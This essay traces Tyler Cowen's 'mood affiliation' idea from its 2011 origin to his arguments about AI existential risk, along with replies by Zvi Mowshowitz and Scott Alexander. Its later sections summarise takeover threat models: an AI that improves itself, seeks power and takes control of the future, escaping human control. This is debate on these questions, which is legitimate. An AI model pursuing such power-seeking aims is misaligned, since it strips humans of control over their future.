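# Tyler Cowen's "Mood Affiliation" Fallacy and the Debate over AI Risk

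## What mood affiliation means and where the term comes from

Mood affiliation is the habit of first choosing a mood or attitude, such as optimism or pessimism, and then adopting the views that match it. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, coined the term in 2011 and called the habit a fallacy. He has written the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok, a fellow economist, since 2003. The idea began in moral philosophy and the economics of growth. It later entered the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, in which Cowen and one of his critics each attributed the other side's views to a mood.

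### The two posts of March 2011

A reader asked Cowen about his meta-ethics, meaning his view of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Cowen answered on 27 March in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-ethics, realism, and intuitionism* (2011). He thinks that some acts, such as torturing babies, are objectively wrong, and that no philosophical explanation of the wrongness is more evident than the wrongness itself. But he also thinks that people are bad at detecting moral truth, much as most of us are bad at factoring large numbers in our heads, so he stays agnostic on many ethical issues. The next day, in Facts and Other Stubborn Things' *A good post on ethical realism and intuitionism* (2011), a sympathetic blogger illustrated the difficulty by asking whether it is ethical to keep another person in a cage by force, a harder case than baby torture. The answer depends on what the prisoner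 did, who is caging them and by what procedure.

Cowen noticed that few people share his pair of views. People who believe in objective ethics tend to make many detailed moral judgments. His colleague Bryan Caplan, for instance, holds that taxation is wrong because it breaks the common-sense rule against taking other people's things. People who are unsure about such judgments tend to doubt that ethics is objective at all. Whether moral truths exist is a separate question from how well anyone can discern them, so four combinations of answers are possible, but most people hold one of two. Cowen explained this by saying that people start by "choosing a mood or attitude", then look for various views that suit it, and justify those views to themselves by the mood. He did not name the moods in this case, though confidence and doubt would fit.

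Clustering of this kind is only weak evidence of mood affiliation by itself. Someone who finds moral truths obvious has a reason to believe both that they exist and that people can list them, so mood need not explain why that person holds both views. A cluster of views suggests mood affiliation only if the views are independent of each other.

In an aside, Cowen added that in debates about economic growth the underlying mood is often optimism or pessimism as such. Growth was an obvious example for him to choose, because in January 2011 he had published *The Great Stagnation*, a short book on the subject. In it he argued that American wages had stagnated because the economy had used up its "low-hanging fruit", such as unused land, the great breakthroughs in transport and electricity, and the spread of schooling. He was pessimistic about the decades since 1973 but more hopeful about what would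 come later, and the subtitle ends with the forecast that America will "(Eventually) Feel Better". The book is therefore neither simply optimistic nor simply pessimistic about growth.

Marginal Revolution's *The fallacy of mood affiliation* followed on 31 March with four examples, including one from the growth debate. Some people badly want to refute those who predicted in 1899 that the world would run out of innovations, and when an economist says that growth has slowed, they take this as the same prediction. Out of optimism, they reject both the idea that invention will end and the idea that it has slowed recently. But the failure of the 1899 prediction is very little evidence about whether invention has slowed.

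Optimism is also the mood in Cowen's environmental example. A person correctly sees that air and water have become cleaner, and therefore dismisses well-grounded accounts of particular environmental problems. But one river can get worse even while water quality improves on average.

In the case of poverty, the mood is protectiveness. People who see a political war against the interests of the poor are reluctant to present, or even take in, an analysis that puts some of the blame on the poor themselves. Cowen invited his readers to bring up "predatory borrowing" in any discussion of "predatory lending" and see how people react. How lenders behaved and how borrowers behaved are separate questions of fact, and what society owes people in debt is a different question, but people in this mood answer all three according to their wish to defend the poor.

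In the remaining, partisan example, some people take the main purpose of analysis to be raising or lowering the status of Republicans, or of some other group, and judge everyone else's analysis by its effect on that status. Someone hostile to the party then uses that hostility to judge whether a finding about, say, a tax bill is correct, as well as whether the party deserves any credit for the bill.

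Each time, Cowen describes the mood as an "urgent feeling" that a certain kind of view needs to be countered. Two of his four targets are optimists, so he did not use the term only against pessimists. He kept using it for years, and in a later Marginal Revolution post he applied it to the food writer Michael Pollan, whose work he admires, over a ballot measure to require labels on genetically modified food. Cowen wrote that Pollan's case was mostly mood affiliation, because Pollan treated the measure as part of a wider battle against "Big Food" and did not consider the harm to small farmers or the possibility that modified crops lower carbon emissions.

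### Is it a fallacy, and does anyone choose a mood?

Within days, commenters at Econlib, the economics site where Caplan then blogged, objected to the word "fallacy". One of them, Ben, called mood affiliation a bias that everyone is guilty of. Another, hsearles, argued that a fallacy is an error in the steps of an argument. To commit this one, a person would have to argue that there is an economy, that optimism is the right mood, and that there is therefore no Great Stagnation, and hsearles said no reputable scholar argues like that. hsearles thought Cowen had found a cause of error in how people weigh premises.

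The objection is correct, and it affects how to detect mood affiliation. A logician can find a fallacy by reading a single argument closely. But a mood may bias how a person weighs evidence and still leave every step of their argument valid, so one has to look for it in the pattern of their views across many subjects.

The economist David Henderson returned to the subject at Econlib in October 2019. He thought the idea was important but its name and definition were wrong. He argued that nobody chooses a mood in Cowen's first three examples. People have reached a conclusion, possibly on strong evidence, and then dismiss whatever seems to contradict it. He added that moods are hard to choose anyway, because they tend to arise from the views a person already holds and the facts they encounter. Henderson proposed calling it the "confirming evidence" fallacy.

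His readers asked how that differed from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. Henderson answered that his version covers a whole view of the world, not only a belief on one narrow issue. A reader called RPLong defended Cowen by arguing that mood affiliation explains how a person comes to hold an opinion, and confirmation bias then protects it. Someone might turn against nuclear power out of a general fear of the technology or distrust of its promoters, then ignore good arguments for it out of confirmation bias. Another reader suggested dropping the word "choose" and saying that people end up in a mood, however that happens, and pick their beliefs to fit it.

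That repair resolves half of Henderson's complaint, because Cowen's idea does not require moods to be voluntary. But it does require moods to come before views, and Henderson thinks views usually come first. Cowen's examples don't show which of them is right, because someone who became an optimist by studying the history of technology would be as irritated by *The Great Stagnation* as someone who was born cheerful.

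Cowen also said little about why people want one mood over another. The law professor Ann Althouse noted this gap in *It seems to me that people are first choosing a mood* (Althouse, 2015). She had been describing something similar, but attributed it to one particular feeling. People want to be comfortable among those around them, so they adopt the group's ideas without thinking them through. In Cowen's version, people generate the ideas themselves, influenced by a feeling they want to have. An observer would find it hard to tell the two apart, since a group's shared opinions often have a shared tone as well.

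### Caplan's defense of moods

Caplan knew from lunch with Cowen that Cowen considered him a great example of the fallacy. In his reply at Econlib, he wrote of Cowen's environmental example that "he's got me in mind". He admitted to the urgent feeling and defended acting on it.

Caplan's defense is partly about teaching. If the environment has improved overall and most people do not know it, the headline should be "better than people think" until they do, and the remaining problems should be presented as exceptions. His other argument is about evidence. He is skeptical of nearly all predictions of disaster, including other libertarians' predictions of hyperinflation, and concedes that he has no time to examine each one. He justifies this skepticism by arguing that if such fears had come true more than rarely, we would be back in the Stone Age or extinct. He concludes that true disasters must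 be very rare, and that those that happen must usually be milder than predicted.

If that argument is sound, Caplan's optimism is a presumption drawn from experience and the charge of mood affiliation fails. Several commenters thought it was unsound. One, called agnostic, objected that it suffers from "survivorship bias" because only those who escaped ruin are around to consult the record. He added that mistaken optimism can wipe you out, while mistaken pessimism only lowers your standard of living. Philo pointed out that humans have become more capable of creating disasters, which makes the past a poor guide. In Caplan's defense, rpl answered that a civilization that prepares for every threat anyone can imagine will spend all its resources on threats that aren't real. The survivorship objection is strongest when the predicted disaster is extinction, because no living species has gone extinct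 before, however great the dangers it faced.

Caplan ended by applying the diagnosis to Cowen himself. He wrote that two moods, "love of ambiguity and sheer contrarianism", unify Cowen's views, and that he would like to see Cowen show that the facts favor a presumption for those moods.

Four years later Caplan gave a more general reply in *The Meaning of Mood*, a Bet On It post that Econlib first ran in December 2015. He agreed that the desire for a mood can lead people into error, but argued that some moods are symptoms of error and others of accuracy. We rightly give more credence to someone who discusses alleged war crimes somberly than to someone who is flippant about them. Caplan took his main example from Alex Epstein, who wrote *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels*. A reasonable person convinced that fossil fuels were a grave danger would be sad that something so useful had terrible side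 effects, and grateful for what it had made possible. He would also be resigned to giving much of it up and determined to save what he could through the best substitutes. Caplan is suspicious of opponents of fossil fuels who show none of these moods.

Caplan named the concept in a January 2016 sequel, also at Econlib. A missing mood is the absence of a feeling that a person would have if he believed what he says. In *The Missing Moods*, on Bet On It, Caplan argued that a reasonable hawk would feel sorrow at having to kill innocent people, but that the hawks he knew showed anger and machismo instead. He argued that a reasonable opponent of immigration would feel anguish at closing off such a good way out of poverty. He also applied the test to his own side, writing that many pacifists sympathize with evil regimes and that he had often heard libertarians sneer at the poor in private.

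Caplan offers the missing mood as a fallible shortcut for people without the time or expertise to examine the claims. But the test assumes that the other person sees the same costs and benefits as the observer, a weakness Caplan does not address. An opponent of immigration who thinks the gains to migrants are small has no reason for anguish, and his calm shows only that he disagrees with Caplan about the gains.

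### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Psychologists use a broader term, motivated reasoning, for cases where a person's wishes bias their reasoning toward a conclusion. Usually the person wants a particular conclusion, as when a smoker looks for flaws in studies on smoking. In mood affiliation, the person wants a tone, such as optimism, and will accept almost any conclusion that has it. The smoker's bias should therefore show up on the subject of smoking, while an optimist of the kind Cowen describes should lean the same way on innovation, clean water and many other largely unrelated subjects.

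Neither diagnosis shows that a claim is false. Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without examining its content, is the genetic fallacy. Someone may believe that growth will recover because he is cheerful by temperament, and he may still be right. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, mocked this kind of reasoning in a 1941 essay and named it "Bulverism" after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. The Bulverist assumes that his opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how he came to be mistaken. Cowen's examples come close to this. He describes the neglected environmental accounts as "well-grounded", which assumes what an optimist might dispute. A diagnosis of mood is only a reason to give less weight to a person's word, which matters most when we cannot check the claim ourselves.

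Even for that purpose, the evidence has to be good. In response to an article on Indigenous Peoples' Day, New Savanna's *Mood regulation and national sentiment* (2020) asks whether the article's writer could say that Columbus's first voyage was an act of courage and imagination without immediately adding that it led to unspeakable cruelty. Both statements may be true, but the blogger suspected that the writer was in a mood in which he could not tolerate the first by itself. The blogger admitted that he did not know whether the writer was ever in a different mood. In a Marginal Revolution post written after the fall of Kabul in August 2021, Cowen argued that the feminization of society had been a large net benefit, and explained that his less glowing remarks about it elsewhere were part of giving the whole picture. He wrote that the most common mistake in reading him is to "over-infer an entire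 mood affiliation from a single post".

### The terms of the AI debate

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. The fear about AI is that developers will build systems that are more capable than people and pursue aims nobody intended, and that nobody will be able to stop them. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. "Doomer" is a common and often unfriendly label for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe. A "booster" expects great good from AI and wants it built quickly. A person can consistently expect enormous benefits from AI and also see a serious chance of disaster, although the labels suggest a single scale.

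Many people first encountered these camps in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that month. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on the use of systems already on the market.

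More than 30,000 people signed, and many who worked on AI policy objected. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how people in the dispute came to identify with one of two camps, one worried about present harms such as discrimination and the other about losing control of future systems. The dispute involves many separate questions, including whether uncontrollable AI could cause human extinction, whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, and whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction. People's answers may correlate with their camp, but many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The paper cites two examples, one of which is a newspaper column that Cowen wrote in June 2023.

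## Cowen's case that moods drive all sides of the AI debate

Cowen fits neither camp well. He wants AI built without delay, has funded research on making it safe, and expects it to raise economic growth only slightly. He does not share the doomers' central fear, and told The Point, in an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, that he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world" or turn people into paper clips. The paper clips come from a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many as possible uses up everything on Earth, including people.

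In December 2022 Cowen gave a talk at the University of St Andrews about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In a passage that New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) quotes, he called it an interesting question, "historically, sociologically", why worry about AI had become intertwined with work such as fighting malaria. He was asking why people hold a belief, and three months later he proposed an answer that he applied to optimists as well as worriers.

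### Copes

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, an essay posted on Marginal Revolution on 27 March, Cowen (2023) begins by observing that most living Americans have taken two things for granted. Their country has dominated much of the world and kept them relatively safe, and no truly radical technology has upset the way they live. Apart from those who remember the Second World War or had to fight in Korea or Vietnam, they have lived in a bubble "outside of history". Cowen expects AI to end the technological calm, and he thinks American dominance may end soon too, depending on what happens in Ukraine and Taiwan.

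Cowen thinks hardly anyone is prepared to live in what he calls "moving" history. He expects it to panic many people, disorient the rest, and cause great upheavals in their fortunes. He compares AI to the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps the religious wars of the seventeenth century. He argues that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He expects AI to do a lot of harm in absolute terms, but considerably more good.

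Most people, he continues, cannot truly imagine living through such a period, so they don't know how to respond. He sees nearly all the responses as "copes", slang for beliefs people adopt because they make a hard situation easier to bear. He finds copes among the optimists, the pessimists and the extreme pessimists. His example of an extreme pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has argued for some two decades that AI more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Cowen does not explain how each response comforts the person who holds it, but certainty itself might be a comfort, whether of paradise or of doom. He adds that AI will upset the lives of the "chattering classes" most of all, which gives the people who write about AI a personal reason to need a cope.

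The essay does not use the phrase "mood affiliation", but its diagnosis is similar, because in both cases people start with a feeling and choose a view to fit it. A cope, however, is a reaction to one particular shock. Someone who is level-headed about every other subject could still be coping with AI, so their other views would not reveal it.

### Radical agnosticism

Cowen argues that people can forecast the near-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but that no one is good at forecasting the medium or long term. He includes Yudkowsky, OpenAI head Sam Altman, and the reader's next-door neighbor among those who can't do it. Nobody alive when printing or fossil fuels were new, he says, had much idea of the changes they would bring. He also imagines an early critic of fire protesting that everything will burn, and remarks that going ahead with fire was good on balance.

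Cowen concludes that when people predict a high existential risk from AGI, it is a mistake to argue back on their terms. He thinks the correct response is radical agnosticism, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other future people imagine, and is not impressed by the argument that it is as likely as the others.

Cowen's claim is about a whole class of arguments, so he does not have to find the flaw in any one of them. A scholar in 1460 might have reasoned that cheap books would carry heresy into every town and that long religious wars would follow. He would have been largely right about the wars but would have missed modern science. A prince who banned the press because of this argument would have made a terrible mistake, even though he could not have refuted it. Cowen thinks a persuasive chain of reasoning about AI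 in the distant future deserves about as much trust as the scholar's, whether it ends in extinction or abundance.

Cowen's agnosticism also gives him a defense against the charge of Bulverism. It gives him a reason to discount long-range forecasts regardless of the forecasters' feelings, and the copes then explain why clever people keep making them. This defense works only if the agnosticism is sound. Critics, including the blogger Scott Alexander, soon argued that the unlikeliness of each specific scenario doesn't justify a relaxed view of the danger. Cowen also makes a long-range forecast himself, that the good will outweigh the bad, and he supports it mainly with the precedents of printing and fire.

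### Why arguing makes people gloomier

Cowen is "a bit distressed" each time he reads about someone arguing himself or herself into the view that AI is a major existential risk. He thinks the arguing itself leads them to this conclusion. People who reason about the far future start from a blank slate. Because destroying is easier than creating, a disaster is easy to describe, and Cowen does it in one word, "boom!" A good future is much harder to describe because people have to see how all its parts fit together. For a world with powerful AI, that might mean explaining how people would earn a living, how courts and armies would adapt, and why rival states would not go to war. The longer people talk, the less they can see how it would all fit, and the more pessimistic they become. They also acquire what he calls an "illusion of predictability".

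As a remedy, Cowen suggests letting one's "inner Hayekian" take over at some point, or perhaps one's inner Popperian. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets and other institutions use knowledge scattered among millions of people, so no single mind could have planned the result. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries that people have yet to make. If either is right, it is normal that we can't see how a good future would work, and this is only weak evidence about whether it will come. Cowen is especially wary of a "nine-part argument" built on concepts that first appeared eleven years earlier on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded.

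This explanation reverses the order of mood affiliation. A person starts with arguments and ends up in a mood, so someone cheerful by temperament could become as gloomy as anyone else. It would be hard to confirm by observation, because people who are already worried have more reason to keep arguing, and the most talkative would then be the gloomiest even if talking had no effect. Cowen's premise can also support the pessimists. If destroying things is easier than creating them, a technology that makes people or machines more capable might be more dangerous for that reason, and some of the gloom would be accurate.

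### The case for going ahead

Cowen anticipates the obvious objection to his agnosticism, that nobody would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long calm is ending with or without AI and people will have to face radical uncertainty whatever they decide. Instead of asking whether to go ahead, he would ask, "do we at least get something for our trouble?" The answer depends on how much danger AI adds. Someone who thinks it greatly increases the chance of extinction can agree that the calm is ending and still prefer to face the future without AI.

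Cowen thinks making intelligence more freely available could have immense benefits and help with other existential risks. AI might also prolong American dominance a little, since American companies lead in it. If they wait, the world may get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He doesn't believe an international agreement could prevent this, because governments can't revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine.

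His last argument is about a society's character. He asks what kind of civilization turns away from more intelligence, and wonders whether a society with so little self-confidence might perish with or without AI. Here he recommends an attitude and treats it as a reason for a policy, which is close to the habit he criticized in 2011.

Cowen favors going ahead with AI, but he also supports constructive work on alignment, as he would support work to improve any other technology. He has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant program. He objects to the worriers' confidence and to the policies they base on it. In an interview that May with the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk, Cowen argued that the worriers needed a more convincing case. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thought they were too willing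 to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

His position on stopping AI has barely changed since. In "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", a column of 15 March 2026 in the online magazine The Free Press, he warned that America's enemies will not slow down even if its government does. He also recounted in The Free Press that when a friend asked him that summer what could stop or significantly slow AI, he replied "Not much".

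### Does Cowen apply the phrase itself to AI?

No example has turned up of Cowen using the phrase "mood affiliation" about AI in his posts, columns and interviews from 2022 to 2026. One may exist, because the phrase is common on his blog, Marginal Revolution. By April 2024 a search for it there returned 149 results, including posts on Covid, inflation and new books. In 2021 he reminded readers that he had expected real wages to fall if the government ran the labor market "hot", and said he had simply refused to make "the mood affiliation move of denying the tradeoff". Another post on the blog praises the forecaster Nate Silver for avoiding the "partisan mood affiliation" of other commentators.

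Cowen therefore offers several diagnoses of the AI debate that resemble mood affiliation but use other terms. These diagnoses differ from one another. A person may adopt a view for comfort, talk himself into it, or profess it without quite believing it, and showing each would require different evidence.

### Boosters and people who expect a bubble

Cowen disagrees with many boosters about growth. Some of them expect explosive growth, in which AI takes over research and production and the economy expands several times faster than any rich country's ever has. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he explained why he doesn't think AI will bring this about and what he thinks limits progress. In a conversation with the founder of the software company Sana, published as Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he said the main bottleneck is adoption, more than intelligence.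 For example, an AI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it on patients, and regulators and hospitals would have to accept it.

By 2026 Cowen had estimated that human bottlenecks would limit AI's effect to raising annual growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent, according to the description of a keynote in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). The increase would shorten the economy's doubling time from 35 years to 28 and leave it about 16 percent larger after thirty years than it would otherwise be. That is a large gain, and Cowen calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, but at 30 percent growth the economy would double in less than three years.

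He makes this forecast even though he rates current AI highly. In the 2025 year-end retrospective of his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, he said that he had called OpenAI's o3 model AGI when it came out that year, perhaps tongue in cheek, but that he also meant it. He thought it largely met the old standard of being as good as human experts, though it could not do every job. So he can agree with the boosters about what AI can do and disagree with them about how fast society will change. This disagreement is less relevant to existential risk, because an AI that escaped human control would not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt it.

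The forecast is also more specific than one might expect from a radical agnostic. Cowen can say that it concerns the nearer future, which he thinks people can predict imperfectly, but then it would need to cover only that period.

He does expect the adjustment to hurt. In May, Fortune (2026) reported him telling a New York conference that "AI will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs, and that the psychological, social and institutional strain may be a harder problem. He expects some people with high status today to end up worse off. This is the same upheaval he predicted for the chattering classes in 2023, and it gives them a motive to believe AI will have little effect.

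Cowen has suggested that mood drives some of the people who call AI a bubble. In *Is AI a Bubble?*, Cowen (2025) argued that it was premature to write off the high valuations of AI companies as a bubble. The line under the headline, which may be an editor's, describes the belief in a bubble as "something of a security blanket", because AI has the power to transform society. He does not claim that the believers must be wrong about share prices. In the summer of 2026, after an AI-oriented hedge fund had lost $35 billion in two weeks, he wrote in The Free Press that he did not dismiss the possibility of a bubble and that one or more big AI companies might go bankrupt. But he expects AI to keep advancing, as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, so a crash would give little lasting comfort to anyone who hopes that AI will go away.

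### Peer review, market prices and superforecasters

In the 2025 retrospective, a listener said he found it depressing to watch Cowen talk past people like Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI at length and has often criticized Cowen, and asked what would make the dialogue about AI risk more productive. "It should be depressing," Cowen answered. He said that the worriers should put their arguments through peer review and develop a literature, and that as far as he could tell they still refused. He also said that market prices do not predict what they claim, and that even superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, mostly do not side with them. He concluded that the burden of proof is on them.

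His producer, Jeff Holmes, asked why they should have to use a method as slow and traditional as peer review when the subject moves fast and people debate it in essays and on social media. Cowen replied that they should do both, and that they had already done the essays and social media. He contrasted peer reviewers, who examine very carefully whether an argument succeeds, with "weird blog commentators". In climate science, he said, years of refereeing had shown that the arguments for warming hold up, with support from many different sources, but that the claim that its costs are rising is much weaker. Refereeing can thus help readers separate the strong parts of a position from the weak ones, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole position because of its tone.

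On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen also said that he has urged philanthropists to fund such a literature and has volunteered to referee papers for free, and that he is "still waiting for the phone to ring". Holmes mentioned Refine, an AI service that gives authors comments like a referee's. Cowen thought it would probably help, but only if the worriers gave it research papers, since he is not asking for comments on blog posts. He agreed with Caplan that one should trust literatures and not individual papers.

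Holmes then asked what was holding the worriers back. Cowen said that he did not understand it, but suspected that some key figures did not want the scrutiny. He accepted that they are sincere and expect their ideas to survive it, but thought that at some other level their distrust of peer review reflects "a kind of insecurity about the arguments". The evidence for this is thin, because someone confident in their arguments might still avoid journals for being too slow, as Holmes had suggested earlier.

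All three checks would reduce some of the influence of mood on the debate. Referees can demand answers to objections, investors lose money when they are wrong, and superforecasters have records that anyone can inspect. But it is awkward for Cowen to rely on the last two. If nobody can foresee the longer-run effects of AI, investors and superforecasters can't either, and their calm is weak evidence that the worriers are wrong. He could still use their calm to show that the worriers have not persuaded people who are paid to judge such claims or practiced at doing so.

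Cowen pressed the point about markets in August 2026. The journalist Tom Chivers had written that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small but real chance that it would kill everyone. Betting against the market would therefore be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen told worriers to keep their ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts, which cost relatively little and pay off only if prices fall a long way. He argued that in most of the bad scenarios, great alarm would come well before everyone died, and the owner could cash in then. If the alarm never came, the puts would have been a mistaken insurance policy.

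Cowen said that few if any of the worriers buy them, and he guessed that "deep down" they sense that AI will have significant costs but won't be that bad. In 2023 he had said that worriers talk themselves into pessimism. If he is right about both, the pessimism they argued themselves into never fully changed their intuitions.

In a follow-up, *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen addressed people who expect the end to come too suddenly for markets to react. He asked how they could be so well informed about it now, and why they hold their view so strongly if no future data will persuade anyone else. He called this position absurd, though not strictly self-contradictory. One of Rob Wiblin's objections was that it is hard to know which stocks to bet against. Cowen answered that, in that case, the risk can't be very systemic.

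The worriers' failure to buy puts is evidence of a hidden belief only if someone with their views ought to buy them. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) replied that most of the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI was bullish, such as "buy Nvidia". They expect AI to become transformative and also see a real chance that it will lead to extinction. Yglesias argued that the first expectation matters most for an ordinary investor, and that the worriers share it with the greatest optimists.

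## The replies of Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander

Cowen's essay of 27 March 2023 drew several replies within three days. Further or Alternatively's blog post *AI risks* (2023) reports that Scott Alexander took issue with the essay, the economics writer Noah Smith broadly agreed with it, Mowshowitz disagreed "at really quite some length", and Cowen answered Alexander. Alexander and Mowshowitz both held that people worry about AI for reasons, and that pointing to the difficulty of prediction does not refute those reasons. In June Mowshowitz went further and suggested that Cowen himself was arguing for the sake of a mood.

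### Mowshowitz's line-by-line response

Mowshowitz writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. In *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host credits him with some of the most comprehensive coverage of AI. His response to Cowen quotes the essay passage by passage and comments on each passage.

He shares much of Cowen's outlook. He thinks nearly every invention of the past 10,000 years was good, and that most of the technologies societies have suppressed would have been good too. He wants more economic growth and less regulation. He expected "great and positive things" from GPT-4 and found its direct risks acceptable, setting aside what might come after it.

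Someone who feared AI out of general gloom should also be gloomy about clean energy, new medicines and house-building, but Mowshowitz wants more of all three. His enthusiasm is weaker evidence against Cowen's claim that worry about AI is a cope, since a cope need not affect his views on other subjects. Optimism can even lead to worry. *Wizards and prophets of AI* argues that the more faith people have in humans' ability to overcome any challenge, the more they should fear a non-human thing that gains the same ability.

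Mowshowitz denied that worried people become pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than a good future. He wrote that he almost never hears this argument, and never as an essential part of anyone's case. He argued that creation has usually won over destruction because humans were the only strong intelligence at work and aimed at things they value, and that a more capable intelligence with other aims would change that.

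His own argument is that if developers build something that is more intelligent than people, works faster and can copy itself, someone will give it a goal. In 2023, people were already building tools to turn GPT models into agents that act on their own. For most ambitious goals, he argues, the most reliable way to succeed is to take control of the future, so a system that can do that will. Unless something goes very right, little that humans value will survive.

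Mowshowitz calls this expectation robust because a person can reject most of the details and still arrive at it. He compares it to predicting, when humans first mastered fire, that they would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. An observer could have predicted this without foreseeing cities or engines. Mowshowitz reads the myth of Prometheus similarly, as a story about gods who forbade fire because it would let humans displace them.

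If he is right, Cowen's mockery of nine-part arguments doesn't apply here, because this argument has only three or four parts. But it depends heavily on each of them, and humans, unlike AI, were not a tool that someone else had designed. The blogger at Further or Alternatively rejected the step from capability to danger. He separated things that harm people when left to themselves, such as hippos and asteroids, from those that do so only when misused, such as knives and grand pianos. He wrote that computers had become vastly better at chess, drawing and conversation without moving from the second group to the first, and that Microsoft had easily stopped the strange behavior of its Bing chatbot. He was as relaxed as Cowen, but his reason was a claim about AI that anyone can check against the behavior of later systems.

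Mowshowitz also used Cowen's agnosticism against him. He argued that if we know nothing about the outcome, we should consider all possible arrangements of matter, or all possible minds, and few of them contain anything we value. This argument is weaker than the one about power because it treats all the possibilities as equally likely, and developers do not pick a mind at random.

At the end he sorted his differences with Cowen into five:

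1. Mowshowitz gives much more probability to particular stories of rapid disaster, such as an AI that improves itself, seeks power and wins before people know there is a contest.
2. He thinks most of the other futures with very capable AI are disasters too, by his values, while Cowen presumes that things will mostly work out.
3. He thinks people can make useful predictions beyond the short term, and sometimes change the outcome. Cowen, as he understands him, thinks they can't.
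4. Cowen treats the advance of AI as settled, since America cannot stop China or make a deal with it. Mowshowitz doubted in 2023 that China could do much more than imitate, and thought that assuming a deal is hopeless makes the race faster and less safe.
5. Cowen thinks Americans have lived outside history and will soon face upheaval with or without AI. Mowshowitz answered that he had gone from rotary phones to the internet and lived through March 2020, and that he did not expect the end of American dominance to put him in physical danger.

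The disagreement about prediction matters most, because if nobody can foresee the longer run, Mowshowitz has no basis for his probabilities. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* criticizes Cowen on this point. According to the post, Cowen had also called recent progress in AI unpredictable, and the people who predicted it correctly are the ones now worried about controlling the systems. Their record is a reason to listen to them, but it comes from forecasting what AI would be able to do, and forecasting how that will affect the world is harder.

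Mowshowitz could nonetheless imagine accepting Cowen's policy. He granted that there might be no way out of a race with China. He considered a hypothetical, without endorsing its numbers, in which humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying if America builds AGI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China builds it. In that case, he wrote, perhaps people should go ahead "with heavy hearts". He added, "No missing moods", borrowing Caplan's term. But he rejected cheerfulness about the policy and the pretense that a risk without an agreed number is close to zero.

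### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Marginal Revolution), Alexander called that last mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to infer from "we cannot know what will happen" that things will be fine. He wrote that people had made the same mistake for years about timing, reasoning that because nobody knew when AGI would arrive, it must be far off. He objected to Cowen's reasoning but thought the optimism might well prove right, since he put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent and so expected humanity to survive.

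Alexander asked his readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. He argued that nobody would treat their complete uncertainty about what would happen as a reason not to worry. He then looked for a version of Cowen's argument that this example would not refute.

One version appeals to base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, so the rate is about zero. Alexander replied that about a dozen times a species has given rise to a more intelligent successor, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped it out, which makes the rate about 100 percent. Choosing between these rates requires an argument about whether AI is more like a printing press or a new species, and Alexander thought Cowen had not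 given one.

Another version is that if no one can prove a danger exists, we should treat its probability as zero. Alexander recalled doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between humans. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

The version closest to Cowen's words relies on there being many possible futures, of which extinction is only one "distant possibility". Suppose someone lists 100 futures, only one of which can happen, and gives each a 1 percent chance. If 30 of them end in disaster, the risk of disaster is 30 percent, even though each future is unlikely. Cowen's premise holds in this example, but a relaxed attitude would still be a mistake.

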